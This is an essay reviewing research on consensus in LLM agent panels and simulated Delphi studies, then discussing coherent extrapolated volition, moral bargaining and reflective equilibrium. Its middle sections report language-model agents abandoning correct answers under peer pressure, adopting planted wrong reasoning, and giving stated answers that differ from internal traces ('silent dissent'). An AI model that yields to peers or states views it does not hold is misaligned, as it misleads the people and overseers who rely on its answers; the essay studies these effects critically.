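| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Not alone, but on seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only on seeing peers' reasoning too | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

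In another 1,687 cases the answer never changed, and 143 fitted none of these patterns. The largest group of changes did not depend on peers. The wording of the instruction also affected how often agents changed their answers. On a different test, GPQA-Diamond, they changed 9% of their answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

Hao and colleagues call the second row "strict conformity". The term probably overstates the peers' influence, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. GPT-4o often answers identical requests differently, so some of these 960 agents might have switched if they had reconsidered alone a second time.

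The third row contains the agents that were moved only by reasons, and slightly more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents may still have had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because about half of those that began with a wrong answer, and kept it when reconsidering alone, had no peer with the right one. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that began with a wrong answer and had a peer with the right one to agents that began with the right answer, adjusting for how many peers shared their first answer. When agents saw only answers, about 33% of the first group corrected their mistake, while 24% of the second gave up the right answer for a peer's wrong one. When they also saw reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%.

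Agents were therefore more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones, contrary to the martingale model. But reasoning made them more likely to adopt both by about the same amount. The gap stayed at eight or nine points, so the agents became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The number of peers with the right answer mattered far more. In a separate test with 250 cases per condition, Hao and colleagues varied how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent ended up right 6% of the time when none of the peers was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

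Reading peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but it did not make the majority vote more accurate. On the questions where agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading peers' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, up from 76.22% for the first answers. It was right 77.18% of the time when agents saw only their peers' answers. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost. Individual accuracy can easily rise without changing the result of a vote. If three of five agents are right and the other two join them, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%,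 but the group's answer stays the same.

Hao and colleagues also ran something close to a false-feedback test, in which one peer gave an invented wrong answer and invented reasons for it. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
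| Text that does nothing to solve the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of being swayed. The differences between rows are more informative. GPT-4o followed the peer more often when the answer came with empty text that looked like reasoning, whereas DeepSeek followed it less often. All three models followed the peer most often when it gave plausible but wrong reasoning. Giving reasons is meant to protect a panel from a false median, which works only if the panel can tell whether the reasons are good.

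### Has an agent that yields changed its mind?

Asch could compare what people said aloud with what they wrote down privately. A language model can't answer privately, since anything it writes is another output, but researchers can examine its activations, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used activations to look for traces of an answer that the agent had given up.

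The questions take two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Ni and Zou call the unstated middle step the "bridge". The model first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain, so if the model represented Spain internally just before saying "Rome", it had not copied Spain from the conversation.

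Ni and Zou read the activations with the "Jacobian lens", a tool that translates a model's state at a given layer into the words the model is disposed to produce. Their score is how often the bridge ranked in the top 100 of the model's vocabulary of at least 128,000 entries, minus the same figure for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means no trace beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum. They repeated the test with the agent's earlier answer hidden. The scores below are for agents that gave in.

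| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In most of these tests the original bridge left a clear trace, so the agents were still working out the premise of an answer they no longer gave. Ni and Zou conclude that agents can agree less than their stated consensus suggests.

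It is harder to say whether the agents privately believed their first answer. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and a model may compute "Spain" whenever it reads that name, whatever it has come to accept about the capital. Consistent with this explanation, the traces remained when the earlier answer was hidden and even when the agent had never answered before. Ni and Zou describe the trace as a represented premise, not a belief.

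A low score is even less informative. In a check on separate facts, a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. Nobody had tried to persuade them, yet the scores fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero for the other three models. An agent that is told what to say may not work out its own answer. The scores also depend on the cut-off: if only the top 10 entries count instead of the top 100, the score with the earlier answer visible drops to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three.

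Evidence that the trace affects the answer would be more convincing. Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original bridge inside agents that had given in. In the smaller Qwen model, this made the first answer the most likely one again in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated place. In the larger Qwen model, the figures were 19% and 9%. Strengthening the bridge had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. These results give some reason to think that the Qwen agents went along with the majority without being fully persuaded.

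Ni and Zou tried counting these hidden opinions instead of the stated ones in unscripted debates among three copies of each model. After the first exchange, the hidden votes were slightly less accurate than the stated votes for all four models.

The effect of hiding an agent's earlier answer matters more in practice. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Meijering and Tobi's experts also changed their judgments less when they could see their previous ones. A designer who leaves earlier answers out of the conversation to save space could unknowingly make a panel much more likely to give in.

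### Fifty experts, one model

Some researchers run entire Delphi studies with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 "virtual experts" with roles such as economist and policy analyst, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The paper credits the roles with making the panel diverse. But copies of one model share the same training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes even before any discussion, and adding more copies helps very little.

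Choi and colleagues prove that a vote among identical agents becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, voting can't correct the error, and a larger group is more likely to be wrong. For example, if there are two possible answers and each agent has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three agents and about 2% of the time with 101.

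A panel made up of copies of one model can therefore reach a high rate of consensus that means very little. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi*, repeated a survey about the future of AI in pathology in which 24 experts had reached consensus on 78% of 180 questions. They asked each of three models every question five times and treated the five replies as a panel. Depending on the model and its randomness setting, these panels reached consensus on between 83% and 100% of the questions. The 100% came from Llama 3 with randomness set to the minimum, where a model gives nearly the same reply every time.

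The five replies came from one model, with no rounds or feedback, so their agreement measures the model's consistency rather than convergence. Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn against reading the higher agreement as greater validity, but they still call their result a successful simulation of a Delphi study.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used panels of five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Between rounds, a mediator model gave them feedback by summarising their estimates and arguments. In one study, the panels estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. Personas played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same persona played by two different models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, differed by 4.8 points in the first round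 and 4.4 at the end.

This is like running a second group from a different starting point, and the groups did not converge. Each panel settled near its own model's answer, and a reader who saw only one panel would have taken its half a point of disagreement to mean near certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models.

Their panels' estimates were accurate where they could be checked. When models predicted how well various AI agents had done on cybersecurity tests, the average estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 or more in nearly every case. Those predictions came from a single round, so they are good evidence that models can make such estimates but don't show whether later rounds help.

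The personas seem to add little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" in another study, the estimates moved by only two or three points. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that personas in conversation drift towards shared ways of framing an issue even when nobody asks them to agree. Personas also don't prevent shared misreadings. One ransomware question gave the share of victims who pay and the average amount paid, and four of the five personas on each panel wrongly multiplied the two before starting their estimate. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panelists' reasoning, not through any disagreement among the panelists.

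### Different models, similar mistakes

A better panel would use different models. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* had models estimate the number of disks in a jar, review machine-learning papers, and look for sabotage in records of another AI's work. On all three tasks, groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached more accurate answers by talking than by averaging their first answers. Groups of copies of a single model did not benefit from talking. This is the best evidence here that models can gain from discussion, though the paper compared discussion with an average, which one bad estimate can distort, and not with a vote.

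Models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more often among more accurate models. This weakens the hope that better models will make better panels, because the errors that remain are the ones a panel is least likely to catch.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on questions models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models can cover most of the options on a multiple-choice question, but a better way of choosing among the answers could clearly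 have improved on the vote.

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to learn when to overrule a majority. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and ended split two to one on 686 of them. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of these splits, about a quarter. Always siding with the dissenter would therefore do much more harm than good, but an organiser who knew when to do so could raise overall accuracy from 74% to 84%.

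He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier on records of the debates. It used 22 features, such as how often other agents had endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the dissenter had held firm throughout and whether anyone had switched sides without giving a substantive reason. The classifier overruled 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it overruled 164 majorities, 94 of them wrongly, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. He and colleagues think the judge shared the debaters' blind spots.

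The classifier's gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose how cautious it should be on each set of questions after seeing which setting worked best. With one setting for all six sets, the gain was 1.1 points. The classifier also relied partly on GPT-4o to score the quality of arguments, although it kept most of its advantage without those scores. It did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were right and a dissenter can point to a specific mistake in a calculation. On commonsense questions, three reversals were right and two were wrong.

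To train the classifier, He and colleagues had to know which dissenters had been right. Nobody can label dissenters that way in a debate about values. An organiser of such a debate could see that a dissenter had held firm, but could not learn from past cases whether dissenters who hold firm tend to be right.

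## Coherent extrapolated volition

Nobody can look up the answer to a question of value, but one can ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should predict this for all of humanity and act on the result only where people's wishes would agree. Nobody has built such a system. Its later rounds of judgment would take place inside an AI's model of people, whereas members of a Delphi panel give their later answers themselves. The people being modeled would therefore not be there to object if the procedure manufactured their agreement.

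In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. For harder questions, the AI needs a procedure for working out how Fred would change and what he would want afterwards. Yudkowsky calls this a "dynamic" and warns that using the word doesn't guarantee that the procedure works, since somebody could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret its waving leaves and call that a dynamic for extrapolating Fred's volition.

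### From Fred's diamond to humanity's wishes

Four clauses describe how the AI should change its model of people before asking what they want.

| If people... | What this allows for | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Mistakes of fact | Fred asks for box B once he knows where the diamond is |
| "thought faster" | Too little time or intelligence | After another week's thought, someone finds a much simpler way to reach a banana |
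| "were more the people we wished we were" | Desires that people would rather not have | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing |
| "had grown up farther together" | The influence of other people | Nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell |

Two more clauses limit where the AI may act. Humanity's predicted course must converge, so if the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. People's wishes must also cohere, which means many people want the same thing and few strongly oppose it. The last two clauses let people's wishes govern the procedure itself. The AI should leave out any desire that people would want it to leave out, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

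Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of a prediction's quality. "Spread" is how unpredictable someone's future wishes are. "Muddle" is how far those wishes contradict one another, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

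These measures affect how much a wish counts. A mild, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it.

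Yudkowsky reconsidered these voting rules before he finished the paper. If the AI needs a great deal of agreement to change anything, people may be unable to correct the programmers' first attempt. He therefore took the rules out of the starting procedure, unless they could be included without making that procedure too hard to change. He also wrote that in 2005 he might scrap the whole idea.

### When people's wishes do not agree

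If people's predicted wishes are too chaotic, the AI is supposed to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, and says that forcing a confident answer would defeat the purpose.

But he does allow the AI to look for a definition of "want" under which people agree. It could vary how far it extrapolates and try evaluating people's wishes in two different orders. He requires that the search be small and stop at the first adequate result, and that somebody check that the answer makes sense. These limits are sensible because the search is risky. An AI that tries enough definitions will eventually find agreement, much as a medical organiser can by choosing a threshold after seeing the ratings. If each definition had an independent 20% chance of producing agreement by accident, the chance of at least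 one accidental agreement would be 49% after three tries and 97% after sixteen.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the explanatory website Arbital, treats disagreement a little differently. If people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and stay out of the choice of toppings. If they appear to agree on nothing, the designers have probably "picked a silly way" to define volition and should think again.

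Counting disagreement against the procedure is reasonable when the AI can't find even a shared wish to avoid being turned into paperclips. As a general rule it is more worrying, because it gives the designers a reason to keep trying until people agree. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the definition that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. It also advises against making coherent extrapolated volition the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, which should have a limited task instead.

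### Three jobs for convergence

Agreement among extrapolated people might be evidence of a moral truth, make the AI's actions fair to everyone, or just determine where the AI should stop. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on these three roles to very different degrees, and each is vulnerable if the procedure causes the agreement.

Convergence in Dalkey's panels was weak evidence of a correct value judgment, because people follow the median whether or not it is right, and simulated people might do the same. Even if they didn't, they could agree because they shared an evolutionary history and an AI that chose what to teach them. Agreement between minds with little in common would be much stronger evidence. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the future, discusses in *Convergence and Compromise* whether aliens and AIs would reach the same ethical views as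 humans. Yudkowsky himself puts little weight on moral truth. He thinks there is probably no single grand theory for everyone to find, and says the AI's verdict would have no moral authority.

He cares more about fairness. The programmers of a superintelligence have no special right to decide the future, so he wants them to refer the question back to everyone. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that worked out the answer from evidence. People who disagree about values might accept a common procedure, particularly before they know what it will recommend.

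On this view, legitimacy comes mostly from real people's consent to the procedure, and the agreement of their simulated successors adds less than it seems to. People who consented because they expected the AI to find out what they would want could fairly complain if it had steered them towards a common answer. They would also have to agree on whom to include. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that weighting everyone alive equally is the obvious choice, since a rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence and a traditionalist might include the dead. Who is included can decide the result, as it can with clinicians from different professions.

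A process that is fair to its participants may also be bad for others. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would agree to exclude the other 20%, or to let people create conscious beings and torture them. He refuses to prohibit these outcomes in advance because that would impose the programmers' values. Arbital suggests approving or rejecting the result based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

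Convergence could serve more modestly as a stopping rule, under which the AI acts only where people agree, without assuming that agreement makes anything true or fair. This is closest to how Yudkowsky uses it. But the rule protects people only because their disagreement stops the AI, so a procedure that removes disagreement also removes the protection. The rule is safest where people agreed before the AI extrapolated anything. For example, almost nobody wants to be turned into paperclips now, so later rounds of extrapolation can't have manufactured that agreement.

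### "Had grown up farther together"

With this clause, Yudkowsky deliberately includes social influence in the extrapolation. He does so because people influence one another, so a prediction that ignored this would be inaccurate, and because he hopes to capture the social forces that make people kinder. The AI could leave out influences that people would not want, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show.

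As in DeGroot's model, any consensus could depend on who listens to whom, and the AI would have to decide who meets whom in its simulation and for how long. Suppose 80 people rate a policy at 0.8, from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), and 20 people rate it at 0.2. If the AI extrapolates each person separately and nobody changes their mind, it finds a substantial minority opposed and may have to wait. If the people talk until each has given everyone's opinion equal weight, they all end up at 0.68 and the AI finds complete agreement. The majority's size has then in effect counted twice, first in shifting the minority's opinions and again when the AI checks for agreement.

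This undermines the protection that Yudkowsky's voting rules offer minorities. A strong objection from a tenth of humanity can block a mild majority only if those people still object at the end.

Leaving the clause out would cause a different problem, because people learn relevant things from one another, as surgeons did from patients' scores. Someone who has never listened to the people a policy would hurt is not well informed about it. An AI could try to separate learning from conformity by running the simulation twice. People would hear the same testimony in both runs but learn how many others agree in only one. Any extra agreement in that run would probably come from knowing how many others agreed.

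Asking people which influences they would want doesn't fully solve the problem, because their answers may depend on influences they have already had. Yudkowsky recognizes that the process has to start with people as they are. Someone who has learned more can define wisdom better, and can improve the definition again after growing wiser, but nobody can begin by asking their wisest self what wisdom is.

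Arbital's summary lists only knowing what the AI knows, considering all the arguments, and having better self-knowledge and self-control. It omits growing up together, which removes one way people could come to conform. But even a person alone has to hear the arguments in some order, and that order could affect their conclusions.

### Can anybody be fully informed?

Philosophers had been discussing a similar idea for decades, mostly about individuals. On a popular account, what is good for a person is whatever she would want if fully informed. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, but still be better off eating some because she would love it. Sobel defends a version of this view in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), although he had criticised such accounts in 1994, as Connie Rosati did in 1995. Both doubted that anyone could have an accurate idea of every life open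 to them. Sobel's example was that someone who has experienced many kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss would be like.

So one experience can make another impossible to appreciate. An AI could partly avoid this by giving each experience to a separate copy of the person. But someone would then have to compare the experiences, and no copy would have had them all.

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should want to correct those desires. As Sobel recounts the argument, replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery would not be a fault. Similarly, improving people's desires makes sense if there is an independent truth for them to track, but philosophers who think that desires create value deny that there is one.

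Sobel replies that a person who wants something under a false impression doesn't want that thing as it really is. Accurate information directs the desire at its real object, and we can see why this is an improvement without an independent standard of value. He compares this to finding out which ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester would have them clean their palate between flavours and would vary the order, without knowing beforehand which flavour ought to win. Enoch disputes this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

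Sobel's reply seems right about Fred's diamond, so it supports the "knew more" clause. It gives less support to the clauses about becoming the people we wish we were and growing up together, because those change the person herself and not just what she knows about her options. The ice cream test also has no exact equivalent for moral arguments. An AI could reset a simulated person after each argument, as though cleaning her palate, but she would eventually have to consider the arguments together, and what she already believed would affect how they struck her.

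The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this kind of worry in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which Forethought cites. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns, and can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have gone badly wrong. If the idealised self's wishes define Carlsmith's values, there is no further fact to check them against.

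Carlsmith's more ordinary example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any false statements. An idealisation process may produce an egoist or an altruist depending on whether it includes reading the novel, and either person would approve of the process that made them. He concludes that the many reasonable ways to idealise somebody can lead to different values, and that the choice of which to trust is partly up to that person.

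### The same arguments in a different order

An invented case shows the effect of order. Nadia is deciding how much weight society should give to people's freedom to take risks relative to their safety. Her view can run from 0 (only safety matters) to 1 (only freedom matters), and she starts at 0.5. There is one good argument for each extreme. If an argument's conclusion is within 0.6 of her current view, she moves halfway towards it. If it is further away, she decides the argument must be mistaken and keeps her view.

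| | Freedom argument first | Safety argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first argument | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After the other argument | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After hearing both again | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| After many repetitions | nearly 1 | nearly 0 |

The argument for freedom moves her to 0.75, and the argument for safety then seems too extreme to be right. If she hears them in the opposite order, she rejects the argument for freedom. The two Nadias have heard the same arguments equally often and agree about every fact. Both views are stable, and each Nadia would think the other had fallen for a bad argument. Neither is obviously irrational, since most people who heard a clever argument for torturing children would also assume it contained a mistake.

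If everyone started between 0.4 and 0.6 and followed Nadia's rule, an AI would find that humanity agreed on whichever value it always presented first, freedom or safety. Presenting both arguments at once, which might seem fairer, is a third way of idealising Nadia. It would give a third answer if the arguments cancelled out, because she would stay at 0.5.

### Running the extrapolation more than once

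Yudkowsky's idea of spread suggests that the AI could address this by running the extrapolation many times and acting only on wishes that appear in nearly every run. The runs would vary the order of the arguments, the people each person associates with and the definition of volition. The AI would then find that Nadia's view depended on the order of the arguments, and it would leave the question open. People who began below 0.4 or above 0.6 would each reach the same view in either order, so the AI could still learn something about their wishes.

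This amounts to running a second panel from a different starting point, and it works only if the runs don't share a bias. If a single AI simulates every run, it could make the same mistake in all of them, just as one machine's bias could have swayed every group in the UK citizens' assembly. Designers could use AI systems built in different ways, although language models from different companies still share many errors.

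Under a strict standard, the AI will also sometimes fail to act on wishes that people really share. If each of ten runs has an independent 90% chance of detecting such a wish, all ten will detect it only 35% of the time. Requiring at least eight to detect it raises this to 93%, but lets through more accidental agreement. Yudkowsky wants the AI to provide something like emergency first aid, and guesses that people's wishes are most likely to agree where the need is most obvious. If he is right, a strict standard would be less likely to block the most urgent help. Still, waiting can prolong suffering that the AI could have relieved.

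He accepts that different starting definitions might settle into different stable results, each best by its own standards, and writes "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Even a bird chirping outside a programmer's window might affect the outcome. He is more candid than most defenders of consensus procedures, and he is right that no procedure could remove every accident. But people would have to judge whether they had ended up somewhere nice, and each version of Nadia would approve of her own world.

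A "Last Judge" could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would help catch an AI that had gone completely wrong, but it would be less useful against a subtle bias. Yudkowsky points out that people from 1800 would have found much about the year 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress. The judge would therefore risk keeping today's mistakes by rejecting everything shocking, or approving the procedure's new mistakes by trusting it too much.

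### Would reflection bring people together?

Yudkowsky expects some agreement because, he argues, many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation should correct. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side wants to harm the other, while the wishes of people who love everybody add up. These arguments make agreement plausible on broad wishes, such as an end to wars, but they give less reason to expect agreement on what people should do once wars have ended.

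Forethought asks the more demanding question of whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, and considers this unlikely even under reasonably good conditions. People with very different values agree today about health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. Given enough technology, though, the first might want to create undifferentiated bliss, which the second could regard as nearly worthless.

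Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If this consensus was manufactured, it later became sincere, as it did among Sherif's participants. So an AI that modelled people's present values perfectly would still start from values that pressure had helped to shape.

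Forethought also argues that people may be close together because they have done so little moral reflection. Two people who set off from the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be near each other, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. If each person's views follow an independent random walk, the expected distance between two people after time *t* grows like this:

$$D(t) \propto \sqrt{t}$$

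In the model, people who reflect for a hundred times as long end up ten times as far apart. This shows why agreement after a little reflection is weak evidence of agreement after a lot. The model can't show that people will diverge, because it assumes that nothing draws them towards a common view, which is the question at issue.

Even people who adopted the same moral theory could want very different futures. Two utilitarians who wanted as much pleasure as possible would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought sees no reason why separate processes of reflection would settle all these questions the same way. If there are such facts, people are more likely to agree about them, but the truth might be so alien that they would not want to act on it. Better advice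 from AI may not help much, since people could choose advisers that share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

Other critics reject the search for a common endpoint more completely. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the assumption that idealised wishes are truer than the messy ones people express. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that our ethics rests on a shared human core. Neither objection refutes Yudkowsky's proposal, because he wants the AI to hold back where people would not agree. But if the critics are right, the AI would have little to do beyond giving emergency help.

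Two recent proposals for AI avoid depending on such agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to help people flourish in many different ways, without assuming that this leads to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) sets minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, and allows different values beyond them. An AI under these rules could not deceive people even if it predicted that an idealised humanity would approve. This gives some protection against manufactured consensus, since no amount of agreement can remove the requirements. But somebody has to choose them, which Yudkowsky was trying to avoid. *Position* defends its choice by arguing that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed.

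### Bargaining between people who still disagree

People don't have to agree about values to agree on what to do. In Forethought's example of "moral trade", Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Both think the world has improved, and neither has changed their mind about what matters. On a much larger scale, most people might want a pleasant version of ordinary life while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

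This is a good alternative to convergence because nobody has an incentive to make the disagreement disappear. People can still reflect first. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies bargaining by a rule named after the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximises

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what the deal is worth to each side and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they would get without one. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, both sides can expect to do better if they first refine their understanding of their own values. Two people might fight over a field until one realises that he only wants the view and the other that she only wants the soil. Reflection helps them here by showing how their values differ.

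Some disagreements leave little to trade. If two groups both want as many resources as possible for different purposes, neither can give any up without a substantial loss to its own goals. Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade also fails people without bargaining power, and Forethought worries that it would reward threats. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from somebody who does.

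The result also depends heavily on what happens if nobody makes a deal. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one proposal, under which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Imagine that 1% of people would create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and the other 99% would all choose it, they can expect the following without a deal:

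$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

Even a future worth nothing to the other 99% would be slightly better for them than hell, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. Whoever decides what happens if talks fail can therefore change the outcome a lot without changing anyone's values.

Forethought also points out that nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, so people may be more willing to accept a common procedure now than once they know how it would affect them.

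## Small trials of value extrapolation

Researchers have tried out parts of value extrapolation on a small scale, though nobody can extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. Philosophers have simulated reasoners that revise their views until those views fit together. Another team asked 500 Americans which changes in someone's values would make that person wiser.

### Fitting judgments and principles together

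The simulated reasoners follow reflective equilibrium, a method that goes back to the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it in *Reflective equilibrium*, you start with your judgments about a subject and look for a few principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, you revise one or the other, and you continue until they fit. Judgments are often about particular cases, but they can also be general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgments differ from principles because they are the views a person actually holds, while principles are a proposed representation of that person's outlook.

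Critics have complained that the method is too vague and permissive to be useful. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded by turning it into a procedure that a computer can follow. Their model has a fixed list of *N* sentences, and a reasoner can accept, reject or take no view on each. A fixed set of arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The reasoner has commitments (the sentences they currently accept or reject) and a theory (a set of principles from the same list). Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, score the combination:

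$$\text{account}=1-\left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^2 \qquad \text{systematicity}=1-\left(\frac{p-1}{c}\right)^2 \qquad \text{faithfulness}=1-\left(\frac{f}{N}\right)^2$$

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The penalty *a* rises by 1 for every commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every sentence the theory settles but the reasoner has no view on. Systematicity is higher for a theory with few principles (*p*) and many implications (*c*, which includes the principles themselves). Faithfulness falls with the number *f* of original commitments the reasoner has dropped or reversed. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues multiplied account by 0.35, systematicity by 0.55 and faithfulness by 0.10, then added the results.

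The reasoner first picks the theory with the highest total score given their commitments, then picks the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. The computer breaks ties at random. The process always stops at such a "fixed point" because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

Suppose Ruth starts with the five judgments in this table. The content is invented, but the logical structure comes from one of Beisbart's examples.

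| Ruth's judgment | "Always keep promises" | "Always do the most good" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit your lonely father, as you promised | Agrees | Agrees |
| Spend a dead friend's money on his grave, as you promised, although a hospital needs it more | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Keep a promise when breaking it would do just as much good | Agrees | No view |
| Break a lunch date to help at a road accident | Disagrees | Agrees |
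| Give your spare coat to a freezing stranger | No view | Agrees |

Neither principle explains all five judgments, and she can't consistently accept both. At first, two theories tie for the best score. One combines keeping promises with giving away the coat, and the other combines doing the most good with keeping the promise when it makes no difference. If the random draw picks the first theory, she continues as follows.

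| Step | Theory | Change in her judgments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep promises, and give away the coat | None | 0.970 |
| 2 | The same | She now thinks she should drive past the accident | 0.987 |
| 3 | Keep promises | None | 0.991 |
| 4 | The same | She no longer has a view on the coat | 0.992 |

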